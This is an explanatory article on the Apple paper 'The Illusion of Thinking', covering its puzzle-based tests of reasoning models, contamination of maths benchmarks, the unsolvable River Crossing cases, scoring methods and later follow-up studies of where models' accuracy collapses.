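# The "Illusion of Thinking" puzzles as a test of reasoning in AI models

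## Why the authors left maths benchmarks for puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* is a research paper on how well AI language models solve increasingly large problems. Six researchers at Apple, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh, Maxwell Horton, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar, released it in June 2025. They gave the models four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and gradually made each one larger. Beyond some size, accuracy fell to zero or close to it, which they call collapse. People have since argued over whether a model that fails to write out a long list of correct moves has failed to reason.

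Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper in November 2025, and the revised text also appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. They answered critics in an appendix, dropped the largest sizes of two puzzles and toned down some of the wording. For example, the June abstract ended with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", and they removed "crucial" and "true" in November.

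Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A standard model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a thinking trace, a long intermediate text in which it may try an approach, check it and start again. Developers get this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of text that led to right answers more likely.

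Thinking traces use many tokens, so comparing scores alone doesn't separate better reasoning from more computation. The authors therefore compared models at equal token budgets using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a standard model that succeeds one time in five, pass@k over ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. If a reasoning model writes ten times as much per attempt, it gets only one attempt for the same number of tokens and must succeed 89 per cent of the time to match the standard model. Pass@k measures whether a model can reach a correct answer, not how reliably it does so, and someone with ten candidate answers and no answer key would still not know which one to submit.

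### The maths comparison

Mirzadeh had already found reasons to distrust scores on maths tests. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), he and his colleagues, three of whom also worked on the puzzle paper, changed the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that models' scores varied, even though the problems required the same reasoning.

"The Illusion of Thinking" starts from a related doubt about what produces the gains of reasoning models. Shojaee and colleagues name three possible sources: more exposure to maths problems in training, more tokens used on each answer, or reasoning ability developed through reinforcement learning. To control for the number of tokens, they compared two pairs of models using the same number. The first pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, with its thinking mode on and off. The second was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese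 company DeepSeek, and DeepSeek-V3, the standard model with the same underlying network.

Each pair was tested on three benchmarks. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems that had been public for years. AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which strong school students take to qualify for the US olympiad. Each year has two exams of 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it by exact match. The 2025 exams took place on 6 and 12 February, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses the exams as a test.

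On MATH-500, the standard models did about as well as the reasoning models when both could use the same number of tokens. The reasoning models did slightly better on AIME24, and their lead was larger on AIME25.

The authors offer two explanations for the widening gap and say that they cannot choose between them. The AIME problems may be harder, and long thinking may help only on hard problems. Or the newer tests may suffer less from data contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A standard model can recall the answer to a problem it was trained on without working it out, so contamination would hide the advantage of thinking on older tests. Under either explanation, thinking helps on problems that a model cannot recall or solve quickly. The older tests are less informative, because nobody can tell how far a score on them reflects difficulty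 and how far it reflects memory.

AIME25 appears to be new to these models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before the exams took place. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month as the exams, which left very little time to train on them.

The authors use human results to decide between difficulty and contamination as explanations. People scored higher on AIME25 than on AIME24, which suggests that the 2025 questions were, if anything, easier, but the models scored lower on them. In the November version, the authors take this as a sign of possible contamination to "some degree", which is more cautious than their wording in June.

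The contamination argument rests on comparing scores between years of AIME, but each year has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model answers N independent questions with accuracy p, the variance of its score is p(1 − p)/N. At p = 0.5 and N = 30, the standard error is about 9 points, which makes the 95 per cent interval roughly 18 points either way. For a difference between two years, it is about 25 points either way. Running the model many times on each question averages out the variation between attempts, but not the variation due to which 30 questions were set that year. This affects comparisons within a pair of models less, because both answer the same questions, whereas the questions change from year to year.

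The human scores are also an imprecise basis for comparison. The sources the authors cite for them cover AIME I, the first of each year's two exams. The entrants also change from year to year, and it is hard to say which year's were stronger. Students qualify through an earlier competition, and *2025 AMC 10 and AMC 12 Cutoff Scores and Qualification Thresholds*, from the tutoring firm Pengi, puts the qualifying mark on one of its papers, the AMC 10A, at 103.5 for the 2024 AIME and 94.5 for the 2025 one. The average mark on that paper also fell, from about 65 to 58, so the lower qualifying mark may reflect a harder paper rather than weaker entrants.

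People and models also find different things hard. Lemmata's blog post *AI Did Well on the 2025 AIME* gives an example from that exam. The question asks how many number pairs belong to either of two families. One family has 51 pairs and the other has 67, but both include (0, 0), so the right answer is 117. Some human entrants forgot the overlap and wrote 118, while the models counted correctly. Human averages include many slips like this, so they are an imperfect guide to how hard an exam is for a model.

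*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of contamination. It compared models' scores on the two years of AIME with those of humans at matching ranks. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than the human scores predicted, often by 10 to 20 per cent, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by about 40 per cent. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent student competition. This method allows for a change in difficulty, but it assumes that entrants in the two years were about equally good. All the models also faced the same few questions, so a 2024 exam that happened to suit machines would have raised all their scores. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, given the smaller discrepancy on HMMT and the size of QwQ's.

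AIME24 was probably contaminated, as Shojaee and Mirzadeh's team suspected, but that does not mean contamination caused the widening gap between reasoning and standard models. To do so, it would have to raise standard models' scores more than reasoning models' scores. Balunovic and colleagues left standard models out of their selection, so their results cannot show whether it did. They also found eight AIME25 problems, mostly the easier ones, online in a similar form, so AIME25 is not perfectly clean either.

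### What puzzles offered instead

The stronger of the authors' two reasons for leaving maths seems to be that they could not control the difficulty of an exam, even one the models had not seen in training. New competitions largely solve the contamination problem, and Balunovic and colleagues built their project on testing models within days of each contest. But the examiners decide how hard a contest is, and researchers cannot know in advance what would count as a slightly harder version of the same problem. Exams also leave little room to measure improvement once models score near the maximum. In Balunovic and colleagues' study, GPT-5 scored 95 per cent on AIME 2025, against 84.4 for the top 1 per cent of human entrants.

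Shojaee and colleagues chose the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World, in which the solver moves disks, checkers, people or blocks under a few simple rules. They list four properties that they wanted:

- The experimenter can adjust the difficulty finely, for instance by adding a disk, while the logic of the puzzle stays the same.
- A solver needs only the rules in the prompt. An AIME question, by contrast, may turn on a theorem or a trick that a model has or has not met.
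- The puzzles avoid the contamination common in established benchmarks.
- A program called a simulator can check a solution exactly, playing the moves one by one and reporting the first illegal one. A wrong AIME answer is just a wrong number, with no indication of where the working went astray.

Exact checking also let the authors examine thinking traces, since the simulator can test the solutions that a model tries and abandons along the way. Mirzadeh emphasised these traces in a message that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*. He wrote that the experiment was "not just about 'solving' the puzzle", and based his criticism of the models on "what we observe from their thoughts".

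The authors write that their "primary aim is not to propose a new benchmark", and that they use existing kinds of problem as tools for experiments. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues had been testing language models on Blocks World and similar planning problems since 2022, and in 2024 they tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Some earlier studies used only three to five blocks. *The Illusion of Thinking* added comparisons between matched pairs of models, a wide range of problem sizes and a study of the models' reasoning traces.

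### Whether the puzzles escape contamination

The third property on the list is doubtful. The Tower of Hanoi is a common exercise in programming courses, and Marcus notes in the same article that code for solving it is freely available online. The authors concede the point in the November version, where they explain that they did not let models write and run programs because solutions to these puzzles are well established and "likely exist in models' training data as standard implementations". But they present the same puzzles in the introduction as a way to avoid contamination.

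Both statements can be true, because a model might have picked up two different things from its training data. It might have memorised an answer, which is the list of moves for a particular puzzle at a particular size, or it might be familiar with the algorithm that generates the list at any size. On an AIME question, a model that remembers "117" gets full marks whether or not it knows the method. Puzzles make it easier to tell the two apart as the problem size, N, goes up. With three disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes seven moves, which many web pages print, and the paper's prompt includes a three-disk solution as an example of the format. With ten disks it takes 1,023 moves, and it seems unlikely that a model has memorised that list in the format the prompt requires.

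A larger N therefore rules out a memorised answer, for practical purposes, but the algorithm is still familiar because the same method solves three disks and ten. The answers also partly overlap, since a ten-disk solution contains the nine-disk solution twice with the pegs renamed, and so on down to patterns that a model has certainly seen. Balunovic and colleagues raise the same objection to maths tests that alter the details of old problems, such as *GSM-Symbolic*. They argue that the altered problems still require the same patterns of reasoning, so changing the details reduces contamination without removing it.

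Shojaee and colleagues themselves use familiarity to explain results on River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking failed the version with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, but almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31. They suggest that examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so models may rarely have been trained on them. This is a guess, since they had no access to the training data and did not count examples. The puzzles also differ in other ways. River Crossing requires checking constraints on both banks and in the boat, while the Tower of Hanoi can be solved by a short procedure without any search. But if the guess is right, exposure to examples still affects the scores, as it did in the maths tests, and a good result on the Tower of Hanoi may be partly due to the thousands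 of pages about it.

Contamination affects some of the paper's results more than others. It normally raises scores, so it could make the Tower of Hanoi look easier for a model than it should, but it is a poor explanation for a collapse. Failure on a puzzle is harder to excuse when the model has very probably seen the solution in code. Contamination is a much bigger problem for comparisons between puzzles, because a difference in scores may reflect how often each puzzle appears online. The authors accept this in the November appendix, where they write that performance cannot be predicted from complexity without regard to training data, and that they mean to track models mostly within each puzzle rather than across puzzles.

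## The four puzzles and how their difficulty is raised

Shojaee and colleagues make each puzzle harder by increasing its problem size, N. They track the effect by solution length, the number of moves needed, which grows with N at a different rate in each puzzle.

| Puzzle | What N counts | Fewest moves | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 | 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten |
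| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | 15 for N = 3, 120 for N = 10 |
| River Crossing | actor-agent pairs | depends on N and the boat | 5 for two pairs, 11 for three |
| Blocks World | blocks | grows about linearly | 7 for four blocks |

### Rules and growth formulas

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

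Before the largest disk can move to the third peg, all the smaller ones must be on the middle peg. If T(N) is the fewest moves for N disks, getting them there takes T(N − 1) moves. Moving the largest disk takes one more, and stacking the others back on top of it takes another T(N − 1):

T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1

Adding 1 to both sides gives T(N) + 1 = 2(T(N − 1) + 1), so T(N) + 1 doubles with every extra disk. It equals 2 for one disk and therefore 2^N for N disks, so T(N) = 2^N − 1. That is 7 moves for three disks, 31 for five, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve.

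In Checker Jumping, N red checkers stand at the left of a line and N blue ones at the right, with one empty space between them. The solver has to swap the two groups. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty space or by jumping into it over one checker of the other colour.

Every red checker has to pass every blue one, and they can only pass by jumping, so a solution contains N² jumps. Checkers of the same colour can't pass each other, so they keep their order and each ends N + 1 spaces from where it started. Together the 2N checkers travel 2N(N + 1) spaces. The jumps cover two spaces each, or 2N² in all, and the remaining 2N spaces need one slide each. The solution therefore takes N² + 2N moves, or (N + 1)² − 1.

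Every solution to Checker Jumping has this length because checkers can't move backward. A solver can also get stuck. With two checkers of each colour, for example, sliding both red ones forward at the start leaves no legal move. But in the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can always undo a move.

In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people and can't travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. "The Illusion of Thinking" uses a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more than three.

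*River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) traces the river crossing puzzle to a collection by Alcuin from about 800 AD, and it later became known as the problem of the jealous husbands. The prompt in *The Illusion of Thinking* closely follows the wording of *A more equitable statement of the jealous husbands puzzle* (The Aperiodical, 2016), which replaced the couples with actors and agents. *The jealous husbands and The missionaries and cannibals* (Pressman and Singmaster, 2016) states that three couples need 11 crossings with a boat that holds two people.

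The prompt also includes a full five-move solution for two pairs as an example of the format, so three pairs is the smallest case that a model has to work out. Three pairs is also the traditional version of the puzzle, which weakens the guess in "The Illusion of Thinking" that models fail there because examples are scarce. Solutions in the paper's notation may well be rare, though.

Blocks World starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and an empty third position. The solver moves one block at a time from the top of a stack to the top of another stack or to an empty position. The goal is a single stack in which blocks from the two original stacks alternate. With four blocks, listed from bottom to top, the first stack starts as A, B and the second as C, D. The goal is D, B, C, A in the first stack.

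That takes seven moves. D has to go at the bottom of the first stack, so A and B must move to the workspace, with B on top because it is needed sooner. The solver can put B on D, A in the workspace and B on A, then build the goal by moving D, B, C and A in turn. The same method works for any even number of blocks and takes 2N − 1 moves, which fits the roughly linear growth that "The Illusion of Thinking" describes.

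### River Crossing cases with no solution

A boat for three can take at most five pairs across, but the June 2025 version of *The Illusion of Thinking* also scored models on larger groups with the same boat. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, pointed out the error. It relied on Efimova, who shows that a boat for two is enough for up to three pairs, that four or five pairs need a boat for three, and that six or more need a boat for four.

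The limit comes from positions with agents on both banks. Everyone then has to be with their own partner, because an actor separated from their agent would be with someone else's. A boat for three can take one pair across, but a pair has to bring it back, which leaves as many pairs on each bank as before. *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (Spahn and Zeilberger, 2022) uses this argument to show that small boats fail for large groups.

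Smaller groups can cross by sending all the agents left on the first bank over at once. This is just possible with five pairs. Three actors get across first, their three agents join them, and one pair brings the boat back. That leaves three agents on the first bank, the most the boat can carry. After those agents cross, the remaining actors can cross on their own. With six pairs, four agents would be left at that point, too many for the boat.

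Pressman and Singmaster recount an earlier mistake about this puzzle. Tartaglia, a sixteenth-century mathematician, published a solution for four couples with a two-person boat, which Bachet later showed was wrong. The June paper's own appendix gives the right limit, describing the three-person boat as meant for "larger puzzles (N ≤ 5)".

Lawsen wrote that models had scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but gave no examples of River Crossing answers in which a model did so. A model would have scored zero whether it called the puzzle impossible or wrote out illegal moves, so the scores for six or more pairs are not evidence for or against the models' ability to reason.

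In the November version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases with six or more pairs. They replied that the models had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable. This is a good defence of their main finding on River Crossing, because the impossible cases can't explain a failure at three pairs. But they don't say that the removed cases had no solution, so someone who reads only the November version could mistake the change for a routine one. The remaining scale is also very short. It runs from two to five pairs, the prompt includes a solution for two, and the boat gets bigger between three and four. A boat that holds four people would have let them use any number of pairs.

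### A hundred pairs in a larger boat

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google. They made minor changes to the original prompts and used only solvable cases, with two to 100 pairs and boats that held two, three or four people. They ran each case ten times.

Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, without using many tokens. It also had little trouble with the two-person boat, including the three-pair case on which the models tested in "The Illusion of Thinking" had collapsed. It struggled with four and five pairs and a three-person boat. It used the most tokens on those cases and succeeded least often with five pairs.

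The 100-pair case is easy because every actor can stay with their own agent throughout, so the constraint never restricts the solver. Pairs 1 and 2 cross together, and pair 1 brings the boat back. Pairs 1 and 3 cross, pair 1 returns, and so on until pair 1 has taken everyone over. For N pairs, this takes N − 1 trips over and N − 2 back, or 2N − 3 in total, which is 197 for 100 pairs. Spahn and Zeilberger show that no shorter solution exists for large groups, but writing this one out mostly means changing one pair's number on every second trip.

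With five pairs and a boat for three, a solver has to separate actors from agents, bring them together and separate them again, with almost no choice of moves in the middle of the crossing. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that such cases are hard because they have very few solutions, but Spahn and Zeilberger's counts don't fit that explanation well. If people of the same kind are interchangeable, five pairs with a boat for three have 25 shortest solutions, while three pairs with a boat for two have only four. Yet Gemini did better with three pairs, which may be partly because that puzzle is famous. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also say that groups of more than five pairs with a boat for three have a broader range of solutions, but by their own criterion those cases have none.

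With only ten runs per case, even ten successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 70 per cent. The experiment also used a different model from those in the original paper, so it can't show how Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 would have done with a larger boat. But it does show that at least one reasoning model could solve three-pair River Crossing in 2025.

### Size and solution length as measures of difficulty

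Neither N nor solution length predicts Gemini's results. Five pairs with a boat for three need 11 crossings, according to BookOfProofs' *Five Jealous Husbands*, yet Gemini did better with 100 pairs, which need 197. Three pairs with a boat for two also need 11 crossings. Gemini handled three pairs easily and struggled with five, so the difference can't be due to the number of crossings.

Lawsen makes a related argument about the Tower of Hanoi, which has by far the longest solutions of the four puzzles but needs very little thought per move. A solver can move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and make the only legal move with another disk on the turns in between. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. A solver who follows this rule never has to search or plan ahead. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of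 moves, which gives the solver more chances to make a mistake, but it doesn't make any single decision harder.

"The Illusion of Thinking" responds in its November appendix to the objection that River Crossing is a harder kind of problem because it offers more choices at each step. It argues that the extra choices matter only at large sizes, and that the search space for an 11-move River Crossing solution is far smaller than the one for a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution. The paper is right about the sizes, since three pairs and a boat can be in only 44 safe arrangements, while eight disks can be in 3^8, or 6,561. But a solver who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't search those arrangements, so the size of the space is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

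"The Illusion of Thinking" says its comparisons are mostly meant to be between sizes of the same puzzle. That is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, where the rules stay the same and each increase in N adds moves. It works less well for River Crossing, because going from three pairs to five changes the boat's capacity as well as the size of the group, and leaves the solution length at 11. Even results within that puzzle therefore don't lie on a single scale of difficulty.

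### The request for the shortest solution

The June prompts for Blocks World and Checker Jumping called for the "minimum sequence of moves", although the simulator checked only that the moves were legal and reached the goal. Lawsen objected that a model following the Blocks World prompt would be attempting a harder problem than the one being graded. A valid solution is easy to find, and known methods quickly find one close to the shortest. Finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Because the prompt didn't indicate that a longer answer would also pass, a model might have spent much of its thinking trace looking for a shorter one.

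The objection is fair as far as the instructions go, but NP-hardness is a weak explanation for the scores. It applies to the general problem, which allows any starting arrangement and any goal. "The Illusion of Thinking" uses one regular pattern that the same short method solves at every even size. Lawsen also says the number of possible moves grows with the square of the number of blocks, but with only three stacks there are never more than six at any step. A model would still have to detect the pattern, and might keep searching for a shorter solution after finding a valid one.

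In Checker Jumping, the word does not affect the answer because every solution has the same length. It no longer appears in either prompt as printed in the November version. However, in a Tower of Hanoi thinking trace in that version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refers to an instruction to "find the minimum sequence of moves", which is not in either version's printed prompt for that puzzle. Either the model misstated its instructions or the printed prompt differs from the one it received.

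## How move lists are checked and what the tests found

All four prompts require a complete list of moves in a fixed format. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, [1, 0, 2] means that disk 1 goes from peg 0 to peg 2. The prompts also require a full list for each possible solution the model explores in its thinking. This let Shojaee and colleagues score those solutions as well as the final answer.

### From text to score

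A program searches the final answer and the thinking trace for anything that looks like a move list, either text after "moves =" or a similar run of brackets. It removes comments, puts the moves into a standard form and discards malformed lists. It also records how far into the trace each list in it appears, and keeps only the first copy of a repeated list.

The simulator for that puzzle then starts from the initial position and plays the moves in order.

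| Puzzle | What a move contains | What the simulator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disk, old peg, new peg | both pegs exist, the named disk is on top of the old peg, and it doesn't land on a smaller disk |
| Checker Jumping | colour, old position, new position | a checker of that colour is there, the new position is empty, and the checker slides forward one space or jumps forward over one of the other colour |
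| River Crossing | people in the boat | the boat is neither empty nor too full, its passengers start on the right side, and every actor is safe in the boat and on both banks |
| Blocks World | block, old stack, new stack | both stacks exist and the named block is on top of the old one |

The simulator passes an answer only if every move is legal and the final position matches the goal. A Tower of Hanoi answer that uses more moves than necessary still passes, but a 1,023-move answer with one illegal move scores zero, just like an answer that goes wrong immediately. To distinguish such cases, "The Illusion of Thinking" also records which move failed first and the type of error.

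The Tower of Hanoi format requires a little extra bookkeeping, because the model must name the disk in each move as well as the two pegs. The pegs already determine which disk moves, but the model fails if it names the wrong one.

In the June version, the authors generated 25 answers for each puzzle at each size and averaged the results. The November version describes 25 analysed samples, filtered to ensure they followed the requested format. This could matter for large puzzles, where a model may decline to write out hundreds of moves. If the filter removes such answers, the reported accuracy covers only the attempts that produced a list.

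Some scores don't fit a sample of 25. The November version gives DeepSeek-R1 an accuracy of 44.1 per cent on Blocks World with four blocks, but with 25 answers every score is a multiple of 4 per cent. The smallest sample that gives 44.1 per cent is 34. A score of zero also leaves some uncertainty, since a model that succeeds 11 per cent of the time would fail all 25 attempts about one time in 20.

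### A River Crossing answer, move by move

The November appendix includes an answer by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, to River Crossing with two pairs. The actors are a1 and a2, and their agents are A1 and A2. This is what happens when the simulator's rules are applied to Claude's five moves:

| Move | Who crosses | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
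| 1 | a1 and A1 go right | a2, A2 | a1, A1 | yes |
| 2 | A1 returns | a2, A1, A2 | a1 | yes |
| 3 | a2 and A2 go right | A1 | a1, a2, A2 | no |
| 4 | A2 returns | A1, A2 | a1, a2 | yes, taken alone |
| 5 | A1 and A2 go right | nobody | everyone | yes, taken alone |

After move 3, a1 is on the right bank with A2 while A1 is still on the left. The rules forbid this, so the first failure move is 3 and the answer scores zero. The authors' note on the trace puts a1 and A2 on the left bank, but the positions Claude wrote down have them on the right. Everyone reaches the right bank in the end, so a program that checked only the final position would have passed this answer.

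Claude could have copied a correct solution from the prompt. In the five-move example there, A2 and a2 cross, A2 returns, both agents cross, A1 returns, and then A1 and a1 cross. Claude's answer starts the same way, with the pairs' numbers swapped. It would be correct if its third and fifth moves were exchanged.

Claude also misapplied the rule in the other direction. Earlier in the trace, it tried the same two opening moves and rejected them because a2 would be with A1 but without A2, although A2 was on the same bank. When it returned to that opening, it missed the real violation on the next move. A single trace can't show how common such errors are, but the whole solution takes only five moves, so the length of the list didn't cause Claude's mistake here.

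### Accuracy as the puzzles grow

Shojaee and colleagues divide their results into three regimes. On small puzzles, standard models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds of model scored zero or close to it, although the reasoning models reached that point at larger sizes than the standard models did. They also compared the models at equal token budgets using pass@k, and found that extra attempts didn't enable either kind to solve the largest puzzles.

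The boundaries between the regimes differ from puzzle to puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at roughly seven to nine disks. The leading reasoning models still solved more than half of the cases that take around 100 moves, or about seven disks. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 18.2 per cent with eight disks and collapsed at nine. On Blocks World, its accuracy was 44.1 per cent on a four-block puzzle that takes only seven moves, and had collapsed by 30 blocks.

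Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as the solutions got longer, but the solution length at which a model failed on one puzzle was a poor guide to where it would fail on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a near-perfect score on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed on 11-move River Crossing. The November version adds that the reasoning models also failed consistently on Checker Jumping cases with solutions of around ten moves.

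The two versions differ on where some of the collapses begin. A passage in the June appendix places complete collapse at more than 15 disks on the Tower of Hanoi and more than 40 blocks on Blocks World, while the corresponding passage in the November version gives eight disks and 30 blocks. The November figure for Hanoi fits the paper's other results much better, since both versions report near-zero accuracy in Claude's thinking traces from eight disks up.

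### Where the answers first go wrong

According to the November version of "The Illusion of Thinking", the first illegal move in Tower of Hanoi typically came around move 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. In River Crossing with three pairs, it came as early as move 4 of 11.

The authors were surprised that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. (The June version made the same point with 15 disks and eight.) The comparison is fair because the shortest 12-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution. Before the eleventh disk can move, the ten smaller disks have to reach the third peg, which is the ten-disk puzzle. A model that fails at move 40 with 12 disks has therefore failed on a move it can make with ten.

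But chance alone would produce some failures like this. If a model made one error per 100 moves on average, about 40 per cent of its answers would contain an error in the first 50 moves, whatever the number of disks. Isolated early failures at 12 disks are weak evidence that models apply the method differently at different sizes. Stronger evidence would be a first error that came consistently earlier on average.

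Across all sizes, reasoning models made their first mistake later on average than their standard counterparts, so thinking seems to have helped. But their failure points were also more spread out, and on puzzles that both kinds of model failed, the standard model sometimes got further.

### Thinking tokens and thinking traces

Reasoning models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to use fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed. Most responses were still well below the length limit. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The June appendix describes this pattern as consistent across three reasoning models, and the November appendix as common to most of the experiments.

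The researchers used the simulators to check the move lists in Claude's reasoning traces. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then wrote incorrect ones, which "The Illusion of Thinking" calls overthinking. On harder puzzles, it usually wrote incorrect solutions first and found a correct one late. It found no correct solutions on puzzles beyond the point where its accuracy collapsed. For the Tower of Hanoi, the November version of the paper counts puzzles with one to four disks as easy and those with five to seven as harder.

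The appendix gives an extreme example of overthinking on a puzzle with two disks. Claude wrote the correct three-move solution almost immediately, then repeated it six times, partly because it suspected a typo in the goal.

Those six repeats wouldn't appear in the authors' analysis, which keeps only the first copy of each list. This could exaggerate the pattern on easy puzzles. Once Claude has written a correct list, rechecking it adds nothing to the data, but every new wrong list still counts. Accuracy would then appear to fall late in the trace even if Claude spent most of that time confirming the right answer. Removing duplicates can't explain why correct lists came late on harder puzzles, though, so that result is more convincing.

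### Supplying the algorithm

"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested whether models would do better if the prompt included an algorithm. The paper argues that finding a solution should take much more computation than following a given procedure. But accuracy barely changed, and the collapse came at about the same puzzle size. The June version reports this test for the Tower of Hanoi, and the November version adds Checker Jumping.

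The two cases test different things. The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode gives a complete solution method. It moves the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and puts the smaller ones back on top. The procedure calls itself to move the smaller stacks, and each call adds exactly one move to the list. With ten disks, a model has to keep track of 1,023 calls but never has to choose between moves.

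Claude also seems to have learned this recipe already. In the two-disk trace, it chooses to "follow the standard algorithm" and then lists the same three steps. If the models had already learned the method, supplying it would have given them little new information, so it isn't surprising that their scores stayed the same. The result still suggests that they had trouble executing the method rather than finding it.

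The Checker Jumping pseudocode is a backtracking search. It goes through the board from left to right, tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. With two checkers of each colour, the search starts by sliding both red checkers forward, which leads to a dead end. A model that follows the pseudocode still has to search for the solution and remember which moves it has already tried.

Checker Jumping can be solved with a direct rule. At any point, each colour has at most one legal move, so a solver only needs to know which colour goes next. With three checkers of each colour, red makes one move, then blue makes two, red three, blue three, red three, blue two and red one. This gives the required 15 moves, and the same pattern works at other sizes. Because the authors supplied a search instead of a rule like this, their Checker Jumping result can't separate executing a solution from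 finding one.

In a cleaner test, Pushkin and Abbé (2026, *LEAD*) gave models the optimal strategy for both puzzles and asked for every move and the resulting position, without allowing tools. In one condition, they asked for a single step at a time and gave the model only the current position. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the error rate on each Tower of Hanoi step was at most 8 per cent for puzzles of up to 12 disks.

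In Checker Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most steps but many on a few. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got some steps wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, had the same problem with 15. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers often failed on these steps because the model kept making the same mistake. Different models mostly struggled with different steps, which suggests that the steps weren't inherently difficult.

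Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having a model predict several moves ahead whenever its answers for the next step disagreed. GPT-5.2 then solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80 per cent of runs. That size is far beyond those at which the 2025 models failed, but the conditions were much easier because the models had a strategy and a separate program broke the task into short pieces.

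### Whether later models still collapse

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle in April 2026. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Difficulty rose in numbered levels, up to level 6 on some puzzles.

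GPT-5 Pro passed about 80 per cent of the tests overall, and Gemini passed more than 70 per cent. The average pass rate across all models dropped most sharply between levels 3 and 4. The results on individual puzzles were uneven:

- On the Tower of Hanoi, every model solved levels 1 and 2. At level 4, only Gemini and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded.
- On River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini remained reliable as the levels rose, while the other models often failed from level 2 onwards.
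- On Checker Jumping, some models failed as early as level 2. GPT-5 Pro lasted longer than the others.
- On Sudoku, GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved level 1. The models failed almost everything else.

The River Crossing result is a clear improvement on the 2025 results, and it agrees with Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro could already solve the three-pair case. But the study reports levels rather than numbers of disks or pairs, so readers can't tell from it how far the point of collapse has moved. Utsho and colleagues also label a single answer a "collapse" if it is incomplete or their program can't read it, so a high rate of collapse in their study may partly reflect unfinished answers or formatting problems.

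The published procedure for checking Checker Jumping answers is also slightly too lenient. The rules allow a jump only over a checker of the other colour, but the procedure checks only that the space in between is occupied. An answer that breaks the rules by jumping a red checker over another red one could therefore pass. This probably makes little difference, because two legal slides would produce the same position.

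In *Lost in Context* (July 2026), Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues tested six models, including Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks. The models generally did worse as the number of disks grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 gave up on nearly all of the hardest puzzles.

Igbinedion and colleagues also separated failures in which a model gave up from those in which it tried but got the answer wrong. They used a panel of language models to look for statements in the thinking traces that the task was too long or beyond the model's capacity. Giving up accounted for 73 per cent of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, but only 11 per cent for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy scores alone don't show this difference, because both kinds of failure score zero.

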